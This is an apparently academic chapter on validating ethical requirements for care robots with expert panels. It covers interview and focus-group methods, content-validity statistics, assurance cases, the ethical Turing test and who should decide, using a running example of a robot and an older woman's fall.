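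Two of the researchers interviewed each expert individually. For every rule, they asked whether it was correct and effective in reducing unethical behaviour, whether it had been matched to the right principles, and whether its labels were right. After the last rule, they asked whether any rules were missing. The researchers revised the rules as the interviews went on, and accepted a suggestion once they all agreed to it.

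The experts generally found the rules correct, but they also changed them. The main changes were:

- The first rule covers the start of a training session. Its last exception originally dealt with a user's physical discomfort. After comments from the first and third experts, it dealt with a user who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm, so the robot asks before it leaves the door open.
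- The third expert proposed two further rules for the user's answer, one for yes and one for no. The fourth adjusted them slightly to avoid inconsistencies.
- The first expert suggested a rule for users who complain of tiredness while exercising. The robot encourages them, unless they have said that they prefer to exercise in silence.
- The third expert pointed out that a request for medical data involves both the patient and the person asking. The researchers therefore noted which of the two each principle applies to.

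The experts disagreed about the rule that forbids the robot to share medical data without the user's consent. The researchers had linked this rule to autonomy, and two experts agreed, but another argued that it reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy. The researchers followed the single expert. A good reason can justify siding with the minority, but the paper does not explain why the researchers did so here. The choice could matter in the case of the fall. If consent is only a legal matter, the robot may tell the daughter wherever the law allows it, but if consent protects the woman's autonomy, her refusal matters even where the law does not require consent.

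The fourth and last expert suggested only minor adjustments to the text, which the other three had already corrected. The rules may have become stable by then, or this expert may have been less critical than the others. The researchers could have checked this by showing the final version to the first expert. Their method also prevented them from measuring agreement, because the four experts did not all judge the same text.

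The panel included no clinicians or patients, although De Sanctis and colleagues' process calls for examining rules with domain experts and stakeholders. Their absence may have affected the rule about tiredness. The patients at the rehabilitation centre have diabetes, and tiredness during exercise can be a sign of low blood sugar. A diabetes nurse would probably have wanted the robot to check the patient's glucose before encouraging more repetitions, but the rule doesn't mention glucose. The patient may still be safe, because the robot receives glucose readings from a smartwatch and its ordinary software can alert staff to anomalies.

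The rule about the door has a different problem. The published version adds an exception that the robot should do nothing if it has not asked for permission. Because later exceptions override earlier ones, a robot that followed this wording would never ask. The wording may be a misprint, and the rule in the software may be different. Still, a reader who agrees with a rule's purpose can easily miss such an error, which is another reason to have panel members work out what the robot would do in a particular case.

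The researchers published the interview guide, all four transcripts and every version of the rules, so readers can check the study. The web page for this material, *Enforcing Ethics at Runtime in Autonomous Systems*, also has instructions for reproducing the analysis.

### Bringing ethicists together in groups

The Human-Robot Interaction (HRI) Value Compass is a web tool that helps researchers identify values that a planned robot may affect. The two focus groups behind it worked at an earlier stage, on the values from which a team might derive requirements. In *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) first reviewed literature on social robots in health care, education and private homes. They extracted 235 relevant passages from 43 publications and sorted them into 24 topics under nine values.

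They then invited fourteen European experts in the ethics and philosophy of technology, seven women and seven men, by email. Four men and two women agreed to take part: two professors, a lecturer and three postdoctoral researchers. Because of the participants' schedules, the researchers held two online sessions of about two hours each. One researcher moderated and another took notes. The paper lists three participants in the first session and two in the second, and does not specify which session the sixth joined.

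Each session had three parts:

1. For 40 minutes, participants read four invented scenarios about elderly care, autism therapy, children's learning and help at home. They wrote down the moral values they noticed on virtual sticky notes, and only then discussed them. The researchers had drafted the scenarios with ChatGPT and removed any mention of values.
2. For 20 minutes, participants reviewed the list of topics and values from the literature.
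3. For about an hour, they discussed how the values depend on context, such as who uses the robot, where, for how long and why.

Participants named values before they saw the researchers' list, so the list could not limit what they thought of. They also wrote before they spoke, which gave less confident members a chance to contribute. De Sanctis and colleagues, by contrast, asked about missing rules only after the expert had gone through all the existing ones, when the expert may already have been thinking in the researchers' categories.

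After the sessions, Abbo and colleagues had 26 topics under eight values. They added topics on algorithmic bias and on disclosing that a robot is a robot. They removed the values "empowerment" and "truth" and moved their topics to other values. Physical dependence on the robot came under a new value, "agency", while emotional dependence stayed under "autonomy". "Equality" became "equity", and the topic of fairness changed from treating everyone equally to treating everyone fairly according to their needs.

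Some changes in wording would affect the fall robot. The topic "access" originally covered users "or others" who could see the robot's data. In the final version, the others must be people the user has selected, so the daughter would need her mother's permission. The topic "control" originally included keeping a human in the loop, but now covers only robots that physically constrain or force the user. A robot that telephones the daughter despite the woman's refusal does neither, so a team using the final list as a checklist might not consider her refusal under this heading. The team should keep earlier versions of such a list and check what the revisions have removed.

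Abbo and colleagues report that their analysis reached data saturation, the point at which further sessions would add nothing new. This is hard to establish with two small groups. All six participants came from the ethics and philosophy of technology, and the literature reviewed was mainly Western, as the researchers acknowledge. A group of home-care nurses, or of older people in China, might well have added to the list of requirements.

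### Measuring agreement

When all members have rated the same wording, the team can calculate how far they agree. Three common measures come from research on tests and questionnaires, where experts similarly judge whether each question belongs.

The psychologist Charles Lawshe introduced the content validity ratio in *A Quantitative Approach to Content Validity* (1975). Experts rate each item as essential, useful but not essential, or not necessary. If n of N experts call it essential, the ratio is

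CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio is 1 if everyone calls the item essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if nobody does. If seven of eight experts call F5 essential, the ratio is (7 − 4)/4 = 0.75.

The item content validity index is simpler. In *Determination and Quantification of Content Validity* (1986), the nursing researcher Mary Lynn described its use with a four-point scale of relevance. The index is the share of experts who choose one of the top two points:

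I = A/N

where A is the number of experts who rate the item as relevant. Seven of eight gives 0.875. Lynn advised that a panel of five or fewer should be unanimous.

A high index may partly be due to luck, especially in a small panel. Polit, Beck and Owen therefore proposed a correction in *Is the CVI an Acceptable Indicator of Content Validity?* (2007). They first calculate the probability p that exactly A of N experts would rate an item as relevant if each of them tossed a coin:

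p = C(N, A) × 0.5^N

Here C(N, A) is the number of ways to choose A experts from N. The corrected value is

κ = (I − p) / (1 − p)

For seven of eight, C(8, 7) = 8, so p = 8/256 = 0.031. The corrected value is (0.875 − 0.031)/(1 − 0.031), or about 0.87. For three of four, p = 4/16 = 0.25, and the corrected value is (0.75 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or about 0.67.

The table uses the same count of favourable answers for all three measures, although Lawshe's question is stricter than the one about relevance. The last column gives the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the share of all experts who would agree, assuming the panel is a random sample of them.

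| Favourable answers | Lawshe's ratio | Item index | Corrected value | 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 19% |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 4 of 8 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 16% |
| 7 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.87 | 47% |
| 8 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 63% |

For the same count, Lawshe's ratio is always twice the item index, minus 1, so reporting both for one question adds no information. A team can still learn something by asking experts both whether an item is relevant and whether it is essential, because an item that everyone finds relevant but few find essential may be a candidate for a later version of the robot.

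When a panel of eight splits evenly, the corrected value is 0.31, although one would expect a correction for chance to give about zero. The value is this high because p is the probability of one exact count, which is only 0.27 for four of eight. The correction therefore makes little difference in larger panels and shouldn't reassure anyone about an item that half the panel rejected.

All three measures give four out of four a perfect score, but such a small panel leaves a lot of uncertainty. If a share q of all experts would accept a requirement, the probability that four randomly chosen experts all accept it is q⁴. For q = 0.4, this is about 2.6%, just above the 2.5% cutoff that sets the lower bound of the interval, so the lower bound is slightly below 40%. A unanimous panel of four is therefore compatible with most experts being against the requirement. About 35 experts would have to agree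 unanimously to raise the lower bound to 90%.

In practice the uncertainty is greater, because panels are almost never random samples. Four colleagues who publish on the same rule language may agree for reasons that other experts don't share, and no formula can correct for this.

A long list also makes it more likely that some item will win unanimous approval by chance. If four members rated thirteen functions by tossing coins, each function would have a 1 in 16 chance of unanimous approval, and the chance that at least one would get it is 1 − (15/16)¹³, or about 57%. Experts don't rate at random, but some approvals on a long list may come from members who were tired or had no firm opinion. The form should therefore include "I can't judge this", and the team should report how often members chose it. Members who choose it should not count towards N for that item, and the team should decide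 beforehand how many remaining ratings it needs.

The measures are best used to sort the list of requirements. The team can use low scores to find the requirements that need attention, and the experts' reasons to decide what to change. This use leaves open whether a high score shows that a requirement is ethically right.

### Faults and their signs

Many faults in a panel leave signs in its records, so an outside reader can often find them:

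| Fault | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leading questions | The questions name the answer the team hopes for, and nearly every answer begins with yes. | Ask for a case in which the requirement would fail. |
| Authors as interviewers | Experts suggest changes of wording but rarely reject a whole requirement. | Have an outsider conduct the interviews and sort the answers. |
| One discipline only | Many comments concern the same kind of problem, such as logic or labels, and none concern medicine or law. | Compare the members with the list of knowledge the panel needs. |
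| No affected people | Members talk about what users would "probably" want. | Recruit and pay people who have been in the situation. |
| No way to add a missing requirement | The list leaves the panel as long as it was, or shorter. | Ask an open question before members see the list, and again at the end. |

These signs justify suspicion but aren't proof, since experts may approve nearly everything because the list is good. The team can test this by including one or two requirements it knows are faulty, such as "the robot shall inform the daughter before it speaks to the user". If a member approves them all, the team should give less weight to that member's other approvals. The team should tell the panel beforehand that the list may contain deliberate errors, so that nobody feels tricked.

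De Sanctis and colleagues asked whether each rule was "correct and effective", which is a mild form of the first fault because the wording suggests a favourable answer and combines two questions. A rule can be correct but have no effect because its condition never occurs. They also conducted the interviews themselves, and an expert may hesitate to tell two colleagues that their rule is misguided. However, authors know their rules well enough to ask useful follow-up questions, and these experts did propose new rules. Readers can judge from the published transcripts how freely the experts spoke.

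De Sanctis and colleagues recognise that the experts' subjective opinions could have affected the evaluation. They say convenience sampling helped reduce this threat, but it is more likely to increase it. Abbo and colleagues avoided part of the problem by inviting experts from several parts of Europe, though fewer than half of them took part. People who accept such an invitation may care more about the subject than those who decline.

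### Putting the results into an assurance case

The team can record the panel's ratings, reasons and changes, along with any objections it could not resolve, in an assurance case, which is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence meant to show that a system meets given requirements. Engineers have long used assurance cases for safety in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) adapt them to the ethics of AI, partly because they find that ethical checklists mostly collect yes-or-no answers and give developers little guidance.

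Their approach has three "pillars". The first is user requirements, which state the ethical concerns that matter to the users of a particular system, so that the case can focus on them. The second is evidence, which must be sufficient to explain why people can trust the system in that use. The third is validation, in which experts in AI ethics or regulators examine the evidence before they endorse the system. Zhou and Chen applied the approach to an AI system that shortlists job applicants.

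Experts can have two roles in an assurance case, because not everyone uses "validation" the way requirements engineers do. The fall panel's ratings are evidence that the requirements are right, and someone then has to judge whether that evidence is good enough. The same people should not do both, since they would be assessing their own work.

To decide which claims the case needs, Zhou and Chen use System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from safety engineering. The analyst starts from a loss, meaning an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, and works back to the actions that could lead to it. For the fall robot, one analysis might look like this:

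1. Loss: the daughter learns of the fall although her mother refused to let the robot tell her.
2. Hazard: the robot has prepared a message that reveals the fall but has not yet sent it.
3. Unsafe action: the robot sends the weekly activity summary while the refusal is still in force.
4. Cause: the program that writes the summary uses movement data and never looks up the refusal.
5. Constraint: the program must pass every summary through F5, which checks outgoing messages, before the robot sends it.

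This analysis gives the team a precise reason for F5, which it can show to the panel. The results then support separate claims in the assurance case, as in this invented extract:

| Claim | Evidence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| F5 is the right requirement. | Seven of eight members rated it as relevant and gave reasons; the lawyer confirmed the legal basis. | The lawyer knows the law of only one country. |
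| The robot meets F5. | Testers found no trace of a fall in 200 weekly summaries. | They did not test video calls. |
| F5 covers every message that could reveal a fall. | Members named possible messages before they saw the team's list. | Nobody on the panel had used this type of robot at home. |

The panel's ratings support only the first claim, and the 200 clean summaries support only the second. If the team put all the evidence under a single claim such as "the robot respects privacy", a strong test result could hide weak evidence from the panel.

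The last column is at least as important as the evidence. Zhou and Chen discuss "assurance weakeners", such as missing evidence and faulty arguments, which reduce the confidence that a case deserves. The eighth member's objection to F5 also belongs in this column, along with the team's answer. A regulator can then decide whether the answer is good enough, which would be impossible if the case gave only the figure 0.875.

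Zhou and Chen also point out that an assurance case needs continual updating, because developers keep changing the data and the models. A panel's ratings need updating too, because they apply only to the wording that the members saw. If the manufacturer later shortens the thirty-second pause in F7 to five seconds, the approval of seven members does not support the new requirement. The team should store the version of each requirement with its ratings, and ask the panel again when a change could affect the members' reasons.

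## What experts' agreement can and cannot show

Suppose seven of the eight panel members approve F5, the function that checks the fall robot's outgoing messages against the law and the woman's wishes. The team may conclude that F5 is clear and buildable, that the list of functions is complete, and that it is right for the robot not to tell the daughter about the fall. The vote supports some of these claims much better than others.

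### Clear, complete or right

Agreement is good evidence that a requirement is clear if the experts independently worked out the same behaviour from its wording. A programmer's reading matters more here than a philosopher's, because the programmer has to turn the requirement into code. Roboticists and software engineers can judge whether F5 is buildable, though a prototype can prove them wrong.

A vote on a list of functions reveals little about whether the list is complete, because experts vote only on the functions it includes. People who have seen many falls or had one are the most useful experts for finding what is missing. The team can roughly estimate how many dangers have been missed by asking two groups separately. Suppose the nurses list 12 dangers after a fall and the older members list 10, with six on both lists. The nurses listed six of the older members' 10 dangers, or 60%. If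 they also listed 60% of all dangers, the total is 12/0.6 = 20. The two groups have named 16 between them, so about four are still missing. The number missing is probably higher, since both groups tend to notice the obvious dangers.

No prototype can show that F5 is ethically right or wrong. An article on AIhub criticises systems that infer ethics from examples or surroundings, because neither a principle's popularity nor people's belief that it is ethical justifies it. This also applies to a panel's vote. The members' reasons may justify F5, but the number of members who hold them is at most a sign that the reasons are good, and only if the members are good judges of such reasons.

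### When everyone has signed off

One response is to ask stakeholders for their values, build these into the system in a readable form, and have them approve the result. Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that this does not guarantee a correct system. Their example is a simpler version of the smart home that would not evacuate.

At night, with a fire in the house, the home can switch on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. As before, safety scores 10 and the lights score −1 (for the electricity they use), but leaving the house no longer counts as bad. The plan now fails another condition of the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The software treats one thing as the cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first:

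lights on (−1) → people can see → people leave → people are safe (+10)

At night, nobody would get out without the lights, so the software counts a bad consequence as the means to a good one and forbids the plan, although the total is +9. People can see by day, so a test of the home at noon would not reveal this problem.

Each value looks reasonable by itself, and few stakeholders would object to saving electricity. Dennis and Fisher themselves missed the problem because they had not fully understood the principle's conditions. The team behind the original system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a further consequence of the lights being on, so that having the lights on is no longer bad in itself.

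The model was simplified for the paper, and the printed version seems to have other faults. The principle also requires that at least one intended consequence be positive and none be negative, but the model lists "lights on" as intended and does not list people's safety as intended. If these are slips, they support the paper's argument, because a reviewer could easily overlook them too. A single example is enough to show that sign-off does not guarantee correctness, though not how often it fails.

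Dennis and Fisher propose checking two kinds of property, one of which is whether the software correctly applies its ethical theory. This often means showing that it always picks the least unethical option by its own ranking. They tested this on a robot that used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to compare tasks. A model checker went through the possible comparisons between two or three tasks and confirmed that the robot chose a task that broke the third law (protect yourself) only if every other task broke the first (don't let humans come to harm) or the second (obey them). They stress that this did not validate the laws against stakeholders' values.

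The other kind of property tests whether the rules are the right ones, using scenarios in which people have identified the correct action. For example, the smart home should evacuate in a fire whether it is day or night, and an unmanned aircraft making an emergency landing should use an empty public road only if no empty field is available. A reviewer going through the aircraft's options might also notice that it ranks the road and a field with power lines as equally bad, since both count only as risks to property.

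For the fall robot, a property of the first kind could be "while a refusal is in force, the robot sends the daughter nothing unless an exception applies". Software can check this without a panel. A property of the second kind could be "a woman who refuses help in slurred speech still gets an ambulance". The team needs the panel for this one, because someone has to decide what the robot should do in each scenario. Dennis and Fisher also suggest that a system that learns its users' values could recheck itself against standard scenarios and flag preferences that seem contrary to ordinary ethics. That might catch a preference the daughter had coached into the robot.

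### How far experts disagree

Experts could more easily supply the right answers if they agreed about the basics. For *Formalizing ethical principles within AI systems*, Poszler, Portmann and Lütge (2024) interviewed twelve experts from philosophy, AI and the cognitive sciences about machines that make ethical decisions and "computational ethics", the translation of ethical principles into code. They looked for people who had published on the subject and asked them to recommend others, including severe critics. The table converts percentages from Poszler's dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024), into numbers of experts and shows some of the main reasons.

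| Question | Reason | Experts who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Should machines make or support ethical decisions? | For: they can correct human bias and error. | 8 |
| | For: they decide faster and more precisely. | 5 |
| | Against: they may develop behaviour that nobody foresaw. | 6 |
| | Against: people may wrongly believe that a machine can be ethical. | 4 |
| Should engineers turn ethical principles into code? | For: people can control which principles a system follows. | 9 |
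| | For: the system takes morally relevant facts into account, which leads to fairer outcomes. | 6 |
| | Against: ethics is too complex and dependent on context to code in full. | 10 |
| | Against: the code reinforces human bias. | 9 |
| | Against: there is no agreed truth about which principles to code. | 8 |

These figures count what experts mentioned in conversation rather than votes, so an expert who did not mention an objection may still share it. The same people often argued both ways. Nine experts mentioned control and ten mentioned context, so at least seven of the twelve mentioned both. An expert with such mixed views could approve or reject a requirement depending on what the question brought to mind.

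The experts differed most on content. One considered a patient's age important in American decisions about organ donation but thought it might be controversial in parts of Germany. They agreed more on precautions. Eleven recommended limiting the machine's autonomy, for example by letting a person override it, and ten wanted ways to check and correct it after release. A panel may therefore find it easier to agree on giving the fall robot a stop button than on when it should ignore a refusal. All twelve experts were researchers, so the interviews don't show where nurses or patients would disagree.

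A team can look for such divisions with Q-methodology. Participants rank a set of statements against one another, and a statistical analysis groups people who ranked them similarly. In *A healthy debate*, Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus used it to survey doctors from the Netherlands, Portugal and the United States about the ethics of AI in health care, and found four main perspectives. Similarly, five members of the fall panel might approve F5 because the law requires it, and two because the woman's wishes should count. If the robot went on sale in a country without such a law, the five would lose their reason for approving F5, and the panel would no longer agree.

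### The ethical Turing test

Another way to use experts is to compare their verdicts with the machine's. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its answers from a person's. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe an "ethical Turing test" in which an ethicist and a machine judge the same dilemmas. The machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's, though they do not say how many would be enough.

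GenEth is a system that learns ethical principles from cases. Each case compares two actions by how far they satisfy or violate certain duties, and records which action ethicists prefer. In one case, a driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores 2 points higher than not taking control on staying in lane, but 2 points lower on respecting the driver's autonomy. The ethicists prefer that the car take control. GenEth then searches for a principle that selects the ethicists' preferred action in every case. From six driving cases, it derived several clauses, including one that makes an action preferable if it scores at least one point higher than the alternative on preventing a collision.

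Five ethicists took the test, one of whom worked on the project. The paper mentions 28 questions in each of four domains, but the five ethicists gave 140 answers in total, which implies 28 questions overall. The questions covered medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%. Winfield and colleagues reported that agreement ranged from 75% to 100% across domains, but that is the range across individual ethicists. All five agreed with GenEth on 17 questions, and a majority did on the other 11.

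The project's own ethicist agreed with GenEth on every question. Without that person, the agreement rate falls to 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. Also, 17 of the 28 questions came from cases GenEth had learned from, so only 11 tested whether its principles worked on new cases. Even if those 11 had been a random sample, majority agreement on all of them would not rule out the majority rejecting GenEth's answer in about a quarter of such cases.

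In *GenEth*, a later journal version, Anderson and Anderson (2018) repeat the claim that a consensus of ethicists should guide such systems. Other researchers have since tried a version with lay judges and a language model. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* reports that 286 American adults compared ten pairs of answers about why certain actions were right or wrong. In each pair, a person wrote one answer and GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed, wrote the other. Participants rated the model's answers higher. However, they were judging explanations, and a fluent explanation can be rated highly even if its reasoning would not satisfy an ethicist.

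### Why matching verdicts is not validation

A requirement applies to every case that fits its wording, but a test checks only the cases someone chose. Suppose the panel wants the robot to call an ambulance for a woman of 85 with slurred speech, and to respect the refusal of a lucid woman of 60 with a bruise. A robot that decides by speech matches both verdicts, but so does one that decides by age. They differ only in cases such as a lucid woman of 85 who refuses help, where the second robot would call an ambulance anyway. Testing more cases would eliminate more wrong rules, but only if the team thinks of cases where those rules give the wrong answer.

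The wording of the questions also affects the result. Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the 88% simply by rewording questions to reflect the ethical features more pointedly. This would be a fair way to remove misunderstandings, but it would raise the score without changing the robot, which would have to identify those features itself after a real fall.

Which answers the test offers also matters. The ethicists disagreed most about refusals of treatment, where the only options were to try again or to give up. A nurse might instead ask whether the patient would like to talk about it tomorrow. Experts who review requirements can object that an option is missing, but in a test with fixed answers they have to choose one. Like recall, the overall rate doesn't reflect how serious each mismatch is.

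The test is still useful for checking a design against cases the panel has already judged. Used this way, it works much like Dennis and Fisher's scenarios, provided the team writes the scenarios before it sees how the robot behaves.

### Whether ethicists deserve deference

All this assumes that ethicists' verdicts are worth matching. Anderson and Anderson defend this assumption by arguing that ethicists agree on the right action in many particular cases. They expect consensus in many areas where people are likely to use autonomous machines, partly because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. They add that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. By this standard, the fall robot should probably not decide whether to override a lucid refusal, a question close to the one that divided their panel.

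Others doubt that ethicists are experts in the way that doctors are. In *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, Aijaz (2026) notes that philosophers generally disagree about which theory is best in a given context, and cites David Archard's 2011 article *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*. If ethicists contradict one another, the objection goes, an outsider has no good way to choose whom to believe. Doctors disagree too, but we can often check which of them was right by seeing whether patients recover. If two ethicists disagree about whether the robot should have rung the daughter, we may later learn what harm followed, but not whether it outweighed the woman's wish.

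Ethicists who disagree about theories can still agree about cases. One who cares about consequences and one who cares about rights may both think it wrong for a robot to lie to a woman on the floor. Their agreement is better evidence than agreement among five people who share a theory, because they reached it from different premises. The team should therefore choose ethicists who hold different theories.

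In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) raise a different difficulty, which is that moral theories assume a human is acting, and nobody knows how far they extend to machines. An ethicist may be right about what a neighbour should do after finding the woman but wrong about what a robot should do, because a neighbour can use common sense about when to make an exception.

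Defenders of moral expertise reply that training still helps. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to gather facts and think, is more likely than others to reach a sound conclusion. Ethicists can also spot when someone treats two similar cases differently for no reason. But when the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman gave professional philosophers a series of moral dilemmas, the order influenced their judgments about as much as it influenced other people's. Training may improve people's arguments more than it steadies their first reactions.

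Software can help check ethicists' judgments for consistency. If they judge two cases with identical scores differently, GenEth reports a contradiction, and they have to find a relevant difference or change a verdict. In a 2021 interview with Gounaris and Kosteletos, Susan Leigh Anderson described resolving contradictions as part of a secondary aim of machine ethics, becoming clearer about ethics itself. But consistency is not enough, because someone could consistently hold that daughters are entitled to know everything about their mothers' health.

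The best reason to include ethicists is therefore that they can offer arguments other people can examine. If the ethicist on the fall panel rates F5 as wrong without saying why, her rating deserves no more weight than anyone else's. But the team would need to answer her argument that a weekly summary with a gap in it would mislead the daughter, whatever her training.

### Who should decide

Even a perfect moral expert might not have the right to decide for the woman. A nurse may know better than the woman how dangerous it is to lie on the floor for an hour, but the woman can still be entitled to accept that danger. Experts should be heard, but their knowledge doesn't give them the right to decide about someone else's body, home or information.

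Most procedures for gathering ethical needs only consult affected people, so others can listen to them and then do something else. The fall panel gives its two older members votes, but the other members can outvote either of them unless the objection concerns an unanswered risk of serious harm. In Poszler's interviews, eleven of the twelve experts wanted inclusive participation, but they meant different things by it. One wanted ethicists to filter out clearly wrong solutions before the public gave feedback, while another wanted everyone affected to be involved. Filtering first protects people from bad options, but it also gives ethicists control over what the public may choose.

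Collecting people's opinions also differs from letting them decide. In the University of Leeds podcast episode *What's wrong with formalising ethics for AI?* (2020), Christian Herzog discusses what is missing when an AI aggregates moral opinions gathered from the internet, touching on inclusive deliberation, power relationships and democratic ideals. The woman might say in a survey that families should be open with each other, yet want to make an exception for this fall, and the survey would give her no chance to explain.

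There are good reasons to limit the claim to decide. The daughter is affected too, and if both had a veto, the robot would have no answer whenever they disagreed. A manufacturer also has to choose many of the robot's functions before it knows who the users will be. Users may misunderstand the risks, and some of their choices endanger other people.

These reasons support dividing up the decisions rather than leaving them all to experts. Lawyers can identify what the law already settles, and the manufacturer, advised by engineers, can decide matters such as how the robot stops. Nurses can advise on how long someone may safely lie on the floor. Within those limits, the woman can decide who hears about a fall and how long the robot waits before it asks again. The panel should judge whether the robot offers her a real choice in these decisions and explains it well, but leave the choice to her.

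A woman whose robot tells her daughter about a fall may also need to challenge the robot later. Aijaz proposes five grounds on which third parties can contest a machine's morality: its ethics, its knowledge of the situation, its explanations, its results in practice, and whether people can evaluate and override it. Aijaz considers the last the most important and holds that a human's decision must take precedence over the machine's. But the woman and her daughter want different things after the fall, so the requirement has to specify whose decision counts. Aijaz also acknowledges that people usually contest a system only after its release, and that a problem becomes easier to contest once it affects a whole community. The woman would have to complain alone, after the disclosure she wanted to prevent.
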